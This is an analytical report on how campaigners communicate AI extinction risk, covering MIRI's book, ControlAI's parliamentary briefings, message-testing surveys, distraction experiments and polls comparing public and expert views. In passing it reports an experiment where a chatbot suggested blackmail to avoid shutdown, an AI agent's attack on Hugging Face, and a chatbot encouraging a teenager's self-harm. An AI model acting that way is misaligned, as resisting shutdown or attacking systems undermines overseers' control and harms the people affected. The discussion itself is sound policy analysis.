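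Soares admits that the episode fitted both his view and his friend's, so it couldn't settle which was right. Cruz and Vance may also have understood the warning and not believed it. Still, the mismatch Soares describes is real. People judge a warning by what the speaker asks for, and a modest request makes a terrible danger harder to believe.

Public support for AI safety rules may not be enough to pass a law. After the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans wanted such rules even if they slowed development. He still expected a strong standalone AI bill to struggle, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate.

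### The book and its title

In 2025, Soares cited the early responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as new evidence. He and Yudkowsky argue in the book that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want what its makers intend, so whoever builds one first will get everybody killed. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the geneticist George Church also responded, though Soares and Yudkowsky had only very loose personal connections to people like them. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

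The endorsements show that respected people will put their names to a very blunt book, but they are weaker evidence that bluntness moves politicians. People who dislike a book rarely write a blurb for it, and most elected officials declined to comment. The members of Congress who had praised it privately were not yet willing to do so publicly, and MIRI needs their votes.

An obvious complaint is that the title expresses more certainty than most experts have, including most of the worried ones. Hubinger's figure was above 10 percent. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has given 10 to 20 percent, according to a comment on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 forum post.

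*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky said he expected everyone to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI "under present conditions". MIRI has also said that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do it safely. The title is compatible with a good chance of survival, provided nobody builds a superintelligence too soon. Hinton's percentage isn't directly comparable, because it presumably allows for the chance that nobody builds one. This accounts for only part of the disagreement, since Hubinger works for a company that is trying to build extremely capable AI and presumably doesn't think that success would mean certain death.

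Yudkowsky also holds that the end point of AI development is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. One reader of MIRI's strategy called this a "cop-out", because the distant future is usually harder to predict than the near future. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. That is a fair answer in principle, but climate scientists have detailed models, and as a commenter on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* observed, nobody has comparable models for the risks of AI.

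The title is still honest, because the authors believe it and the candour argument requires them to say so. But it can mislead a listener who takes it for the general opinion of experts. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. That's a good question for someone who thinks the danger is silly, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone dies, since Hinton is one of those laureates and doesn't say that.

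### ControlAI's meetings with politicians

ControlAI, a British non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, has tried speaking plainly to legislators, mostly one at a time. In late 2024 its staff began writing to British parliamentarians they had never met, offering to brief them on extinction risk and asking them to sign a statement. By mid-May 2025 ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, a policy adviser.

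*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that a year later, on 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the total as "more than 125" by 30 July. The detailed figures come from ControlAI and people connected to it. Some ControlAI staff founded the group to which lgonza belongs, a conflict of interest that the article discloses.

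These numbers are good evidence against the fear that politicians will refuse to listen to a campaigner who mentions extinction. They don't show that half of all politicians would sign, because the rate covers only those who agreed to a meeting. Nor do they show that the signatories expect extinction. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions extinction in only one sentence, which says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company bosses have called reducing the risk a global priority. That is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The statement also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a ban, although ControlAI wants one. ControlAI is known for blunt briefings, but it collected these signatures with a fairly mild request,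 much as the drafters of SB 1047 had hoped to collect votes.

A letter dated 11 September 2026 is a better test. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced it three days earlier. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026) says it would ban AI that could seriously damage the country's security because it can displace or get round the human authorities. The number who signed the letter is not far below the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. If they were largely the same people, the blunter request evidently didn't put most supporters off. But Coxon had resigned three days before the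 letter, and the attack on Hugging Face was still recent, so ControlAI's briefings can't explain all of the support.

The government opposed the bill, which was due for a second reading on 13 November. According to Mondaq, it was unlikely to get much further because bills from individual MPs rarely become law. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted an agreement among the G20 countries during Britain's presidency in 2027. The September letter had asked him to use the presidency to seek an international agreement. However, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he based his warning on a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute, and he spoke of control, transparency and independent verification but did not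 mention a ban.

ControlAI's results also complicate the idea that public pressure is what moves politicians. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails to parliamentarians by the spring of 2026, and lgonza estimates that the emails alone won five to ten signatures. That is at most one signature per thousand emails, while about half of the meetings succeeded. Emails from constituents may matter more when MPs have to vote, but a conversation seems to work far better for getting a politician to take extinction seriously for the first time. Most of these conversations, however, were with backbenchers and peers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, companies and other supporters of AI had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers on the subject, and ControlAI had about one.

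### Paying for an audience

To reach everybody else, ControlAI pays people who already have an audience. It worked with online video-makers on 14 videos up to January 2026. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) puts the channels' combined subscribers at more than 20 million, though many of them won't have seen the videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported 1.6 million views for one sponsored video and 1.8 million for another, an episode of the popular science channel SciShow. The videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

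The money bought attention. Only an experiment could show whether it changed anyone's mind, and a view doesn't even mean that someone watched to the end. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode and has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he takes all the views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If a well-briefed presenter leans that way, some of his viewers probably will too. That is acceptable to anyone who believes only in the entitlement argument, because Green's audience heard the warning and could make up their own minds, but not to someone who needs voters to demand a ban.

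Online video also rewards bluntness that has little to do with candour. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail was real, but viewers learn about the findings that attract clicks, which may not be the ones the researchers thought mattered most.

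### Sherman and the burning of laboratories

Sherman's short career at the Center for AI Safety ended over his podcast remark about burning down the labs, which shows what else can go wrong. The Center said the "connotation" of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer he had meant that once people learn AI companies are putting them in danger, "the reasonable reaction is to shut it down".

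The explanation is believable, and it is close to what MIRI says all the time. The original remark went wrong by presenting arson as the right response. A speaker can say that AI may kill everyone, and give a number, without endorsing arson. The episode is good evidence that an organisation that hires a blunt spokesman will have to answer for his metaphors, but it gives little reason to avoid candour about the danger.

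The harder worry is that some listeners will turn to violence. A person who is certain that a few companies are about to kill everyone may decide that burning down an executive's house is the lesser evil. A Substack account in the name of the man accused of attacking Altman's house had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI's head of global affairs, who has an obvious interest in doing so, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer counters that decades of climate warnings haven't produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. That makes a wave of attacks seem unlikely, but it can't rule out another lone attacker. The danger is probably greatest when the speaker presents everyone's death as certain and offers listeners nothing lawful to do about it.

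Even without violence, a bad first impression may last. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* favours telling the general public, citing research that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and are hearing about it for the first time. The same research implies that a failed attempt makes the next one harder, and the post warns against letting "those crazy fringe protestors" be most people's introduction to extinction risk. In the comments, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which has tried to inform the public since 2021, said he thought the protesters did more good than harm. Based on the observatory's research, he recommended having a leading AI professor speak at length in a news outlet that people already trust.

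## The case for starting from concerns people already have

Many people already worry about what AI will do to their jobs or their children. Some campaigners on AI risk would start with those worries and bring up extinction later or not at all.

McCoy, who builds support on the left for Humans First, told Transformer that rich technology men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the "symptoms" and says the disease is that a few billionaire investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. In this view, someone marching against a data centre and someone afraid of superintelligence have the same opponent. McCoy also thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone and needs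 allies with power of their own. He expects the people AI has already hurt to fight hardest.

Sherman told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he means starting from people's everyday worries. The article describes a hypothetical family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the neighbourhood school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would run "full speed ahead" towards all of these concerns. If the town blocked the data centre, McCoy could count that as weakening the companies' power, but Sherman would still have to persuade the family to worry about extinction.

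In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want campaigners to build public pressure over everyday harms, then turn that pressure into rules broad enough to cover catastrophes too. People reached by such a campaign might never hear about extinction. They wrote the paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, with the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, and the agency Blue State.

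### Why extinction might be a bad opening

The CFG paper gives three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death tend to dismiss the reminder and cling harder to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI speeding up its own development sound unreal to them. Finally, they engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

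A teenager's death is much easier to imagine than human extinction. In August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply because of news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, from near zero. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low for years, apart from a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023.

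Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these psychological effects in the case of AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded in moving the public, as they say it did. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people could remember bombed cities. This is reasonable, but it weakens their point about death, because those viewers were also thinking about their own deaths and didn't look away. It suggests that the obstacle with extinction from AI in 2025 was the lack of an example.

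### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly. A theme scores about zero if people pick its messages as most and least compelling equally often. The team weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

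| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 35 to 44 |
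| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The paper's abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics" in a test of what would move people to act, but the results section says it came last or second-last for most groups and fourth among the youngest. Transformer, citing a Seismic poll, reported that existential risk was last on the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic. If it meant this test, it misread a question about action as one about concern. In other polls that the paper cites, about 60 percent of people say they worry about losing control of AI.

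MaxDiff also measures only how persuasive people find messages relative to each other. It can't show whether the losing messages would move nobody, whether the winning ones would move many people, or whether anyone would go on to sign anything. Each theme had just three messages, so wording could matter a lot. A single message about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental health theme's average, which was zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, which is probably true of jobs and children but harder to say of extinction.

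The result for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit the paper's title well, because an attack with such a weapon would be a catastrophe, yet messages about these weapons did better than those about inequality or mental health. The team suspects that current worries about global security raised the score. Another explanation is that people listen to a warning about catastrophe when they can picture it.

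Jobs ranked first, but they may be a weaker choice than that suggests. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a safer subject, since the theme's scores hardly varied from message to message and people without children also ranked it second.

### The Seismic survey and its two audiences

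The paper also draws on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented the results as evidence that people expect AI to make their lives worse in personal ways. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42 percent thought its developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did.

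People ranked the use of AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes making life more pressured and less stable. That would explain why poorer respondents, who have more reason to feel the system isn't working for them, worried more about AI.

It is less clear that a message has to be about the listener's own life. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves than about society. Of 16 issues, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most. CFG's six themes did not include any of these, or surveillance, which is one of the subjects McCoy expects to draw mass protests.

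To find the people easiest to mobilise, Seismic asked respondents to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements. Analysts combined answers that tended to go together, so that a subject covered by several questions wouldn't count several times. They then used a statistical model to group people with similar scores, settling on twenty clusters with a criterion that rewards a close fit to the data but penalises extra complexity. Five clusters stood out for their readiness to take civic action, combined with either concern about AI or a sense that it threatened their jobs. The CFG paper recommends two of these.

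The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, keen users of AI who join protests much more often than average. They are twice as likely as other respondents to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians", about 31.2 million people, are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive, and tend to vote and sign petitions. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. Sixty percent think AI is regulated too little, and 57 percent worry about AI making decisions in war.

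Seismic chose these groups based on what they said in June about their worries and habits. The paper breaks down the October message test by characteristics such as age, gender and vote, but not by these groups, so it doesn't show which messages would work on them. The World Guardians' concern about war suggests some of them would listen to an argument about catastrophe.

### What has changed since 2025

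Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in late July and August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. One story in favour of safety rules worked with conservative and liberal men and women alike. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

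This is closer to Sherman's side roads than to CFG's plan, because it still includes catastrophe. The attack also provides the example that was missing in 2025. But focus groups are small, and people who like a message in one may not act on it afterwards.

Everyday worries about AI don't seem to have faded. Futurion (2026) found in June that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries Seismic had surveyed the year before, and that more of them expected it to worsen unemployment. Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Sweden wasn't in Seismic's survey, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

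Jobs and children are therefore probably still good places to start. AI's low ranking as a problem is less safe to rely on, since by spring 2026 an NBC News poll found that American voters felt worse about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The claim that extinction can't keep people's attention has held up worst, since Coxon's warning reached millions of people in September. But Trippenbach and colleagues were writing about sustained political action, and millions of views don't amount to that.

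### Whether extinction drops out of the demands

Leicht expects an "omnicause", a coalition that takes up everybody's complaints, to drop extinction along the way. The reply in Transformer is that extinction already ranks so low among the public's concerns that it may need other causes to get into a bill at all. CFG's paper cites Leicht approvingly and agrees that nobody should build a movement narrowly about AI safety, but it then recommends the kind of broad movement that he thinks would forget about extinction.

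How much of the worry about existential risk carries over depends on how the everyday harm is connected to it. Some harms are early forms of the same problem. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself although its makers tried to prevent it, they have failed to make an AI system behave as they intended. The fear about superintelligence is that the same failure will happen in a system nobody can switch off. A law requiring companies to show that a model behaves as intended before releasing it would help with both problems.

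Other harms merely attract the same audience. A data centre can push up a town's electricity bills even if the AI it runs is fully under control. If the company builds its own power station, the residents' complaint is resolved but the risk of extinction is unchanged. A ban on new data centres would be different because it would slow AI down, but residents angry about their bills don't need a ban. The test for telling the two kinds of harm apart is whether AI would be any easier to control if the campaign got what it wanted.

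Job loss, the best-scoring theme, relates more closely to some existential risks than to others. Transformer describes "gradual disempowerment" as a natural extension of losing jobs to AI, which makes sense if people hand over more and more work and decisions until they have no influence left. The connection to a sudden takeover is weaker, since an AI that replaces an accountant is doing what the employer wants. McCoy's diagnosis has a similar limit, because even a publicly owned laboratory that answered to voters could build something it couldn't control.

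*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can also make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country full of AI-generated falsehoods might respond badly to an engineered pandemic. Reducing the falsehoods would then make extinction a little less likely, even if it didn't make AI any easier to control.

CFG's own answer to the omnicause worry is "spillover". Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for companies, and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks. CFG compares this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". It admits that spillover isn't automatic and could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans.

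Whether a law prompted by concerns people already have would also reduce the risk of loss of control depends on its details. An auditor who checks how a released chatbot talks to children learns nothing about a stronger model that the company uses only internally. Someone has to argue for including that model, and a campaign whose members have never heard of loss of control would have few people ready to do so.

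Past campaigns suggest that concern about AI's present harms doesn't automatically lead to action on its larger risks. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab describes the protests after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man living in Detroit, because facial recognition software had misidentified him. Activists used the case to campaign for city bans on the technology, but the writer calls such victories "disparate and localized" and says they haven't grown into action on the larger risks.

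Some allies may also disagree about what AI is. In the comments on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay about keeping the field out of unrelated politics, one reader regretted that people worried about AI safety hadn't joined the left, which pays attention to harms already happening. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work. Anyone who believes that would have no reason to support rules for superintelligence. The same reader named two left-wing writers who have described AI wiping out humanity, but another commenter thought both were complaining about cultural decline and mentioned extinction only for effect. The essay's author acknowledged that Sanders takes the risk seriously.

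The essay also warns that climate change became a left-wing cause in the United States partly because activists took positions on everything else. That is a good reason to avoid unrelated causes, but a weak reason to avoid talking about children or jobs. Engagious's story worked with both conservatives and liberals, and Travis M. found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

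### Choosing a reason and hiding one

Someone whose main fear about AI is extinction can start with concerns about children without being insincere, though it may look that way. People often choose which true reason to give first. A mother who wants her son to stop smoking may mention the cost before cancer, because he is short of money and doesn't expect to die young. She isn't deceiving him as long as she really thinks the cost matters and would admit, if he asked, that cancer frightens her more.

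A campaigner can pass the same test, as Sherman does by telling reporters that extinction is his primary concern. A campaigner fails it by pretending to care about children's chatbots, or by denying any worry about extinction when a parent asks. Someone who never lies but hopes that nobody asks is a harder case. Parents who join a group to protect their children, and later learn that its leaders mainly wanted to stop superintelligence, may feel used even if every leaflet was accurate. The group could easily prevent most of this by stating its leaders' main goal on its website.

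CFG published its strategy, so it can't be accused of hiding its aim. The paper's advice about evidence is more worrying. It explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they remember an example, so a case like Adam Raine's makes them think such deaths are more common than they may be. It then recommends vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice can be open about wanting to prevent extinction and still give parents a false idea of the danger to their children. She could avoid that by saying how rare such cases are, if that is known.

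Listeners also judge what a speaker believes by how she spends her time. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, warns Congress, and between appearances posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to doubt her warning. The comparison is unfair to someone who talks about AI and children, since the subject is still AI, but fairer to someone who spends a year on electricity bills and then warns that AI may kill everyone.

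### Whether the two worries compete

People who work on AI's present harms have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers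 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P-values account for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

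| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first (P = 0.00) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The only sign of distraction is a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

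This is good evidence that a single exposure to extinction news doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. Months of such news might have a different effect. The distraction hypothesis also covers only whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, whereas a campaigner deciding whether to lead with jobs needs to know whether hearing about jobs makes people care less about extinction. It would be surprising if the effect were very different in that direction, but the results in the table don't settle it.

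Institutions may have to choose between concerns even if individuals don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Evidence on that is harder to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made more people worry. Even so, a small campaign has limited staff and may get only one meeting with a senator. If it uses that meeting to discuss chatbots and children, it may not get another to discuss extinction.

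## Whether experts and the public believe different things

In September 2026, while Coxon's resignation was still in the news, several American pollsters asked directly about the danger of extinction from AI, and most respondents said they were worried. People who give advice about when to mention extinction assume that the audience isn't already worried about it.

### What Americans told pollsters

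Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Politico reported that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) divides these into 17 percent who thought it "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* adds that 15 percent thought the risk very small and 7 percent saw none. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

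CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Thirty-eight percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Twenty-five percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

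These answers may partly reflect a month of alarming news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of 1,277 adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 had already found that 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, almost the same share as in Politico's poll three years later. The questions differed, so the similar shares don't show that opinion stayed the same. Still, most Americans were willing to agree with a statement of this kind long before any AI agent had broken into Hugging Face.

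Averages can also obscure a change in one part of the public. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same incidents, so those alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Trump's dismissal of the danger as "a hoax", which Common Dreams reported, probably explains part of the difference. If so, some people take their view of extinction from politicians they like rather than from what they know about AI.

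### What experts expect

Pew Research Center (2025) asked AI experts and the public the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 American experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, but only 17 percent of the public did. Fifty-one percent of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. The two groups agreed about regulation, with somewhat more than half of each worrying that the government would do too little rather than too much.

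Elon University's *Poll* had a similar result on a narrower subject. In July 2025 it asked 1,005 American adults how AI would affect abilities such as curiosity, creative thinking and decision-making by 2035, and compared their answers with experts' earlier answers. Members of the public were considerably more negative, and were also more likely to say they didn't know. Their uncertainty fits Leicht's picture of a public short of background knowledge, although it is reasonable to be unsure about 2035.

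Pew's results show that AI experts in general are less alarmed than the public, contrary to the assumption that they are more alarmed. But Pew asked about AI's overall effect, and a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still think it might kill everyone. Many AI researchers hold both beliefs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), from the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

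Safety specialists are more pessimistic. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts on several dangers exchange arguments for months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The table gives each group's median estimates.

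| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control future AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
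| Safety specialists, 2021 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research | 20% |
| Safety specialists, 2021 | The same, because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |

There are therefore at least four groups with different views. AI researchers are mostly hopeful but think extinction is a real possibility. Safety specialists think a catastrophe is several times more likely than the researchers do. The public expects less good from AI than the researchers do, and most people also say they are worried about human survival. The superforecasters are far less worried than the other groups, even though they had heard the specialists' arguments.

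All the expert estimates in the table are old by the standards of AI, and the researchers may well have become more worried since 2023. The safety specialists' figures have a bigger weakness, because they come from only 44 people in a field that attracts people who are already worried. They are still useful for measuring the gap because they record what insiders believed.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

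Quinnipiac's 73 percent is the share of people who were concerned, while the researchers' 5 percent is a probability of extinction, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is far more frightened. A person can also be concerned about something without thinking it likely, as parents are about a baby choking. A researcher who gave extinction a 5 percent chance could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, and so could a truck driver who had never tried to put a number on it. The poll result would be the same even if everyone among the 73 percent thought extinction less likely than the median researcher does.

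Politico's scale comes closer to a probability, but "moderate" doesn't stand for a specific one. According to Interia, the next answer below "moderate" was "very small", and a 5 percent chance could fit either. A 5 percent chance of rain is small, but few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. The typical AI researcher, who puts the risk at 5 percent, would belong with the 63 percent if he called it "moderate", but with the minority that Politico's headline left out if he called it "very small".

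Politico wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", in a passage that Common Dreams quoted. The wording was confusing because the 63 percent had said the risk was at least moderate. People who thought the risk very small also believed that AI *could* destroy humanity, and counting them would bring the total to 78 percent.

At the other end of the scale, 17 percent of Americans picked "almost certain", a far more pessimistic answer than Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. Some of them may hold roughly Yudkowsky's view. Others probably chose the strongest answer because they dislike AI or feel that things are going badly. People often answer surveys this way when asked about something they have never had to estimate.

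The questions also cover different lengths of time. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, the tournament covered the period up to 2100, and Politico asked whether AI would "eventually" destroy humanity. A longer period leaves more time for something to go wrong, which greatly raises some people's estimates. Two people who seem to disagree completely about the danger may therefore mostly disagree about when it will come. In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1 percent, compared with 20 percent for the worried group. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other outcomes roughly as bad as extinction, the sceptics' median rose to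 about 30 percent and the worried group's to about 40 percent.

Small changes in wording can also affect answers, and experts are as susceptible to them as anyone else. Grace and colleagues randomly gave researchers different versions of the extinction question. Those who read about "future AI advances" causing the disaster gave a median estimate of 5 percent, while those who read about "human inability to control" advanced AI gave 10 percent. The second is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning the loss of control seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. If a few words can double the estimate given by people who build AI systems, a ten-point difference between two polls of the general public is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

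The choice of answers has a similar effect in polls of the public. Politico asked people whether AI development should pause or continue, and 48 percent chose the pause. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The polls' wording also differed in other ways, so Politico's lack of a middle option may not explain the whole difference, but many people who choose a pause over continuing evidently want something milder.

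Pollsters' margins of error don't include the effect of asking a different question. Politico's margin of 2.2 points describes how far its result might differ by chance from what all American adults would say in answer to the same question, and the effect of changing the question is much larger.

### What people have in mind when they say yes
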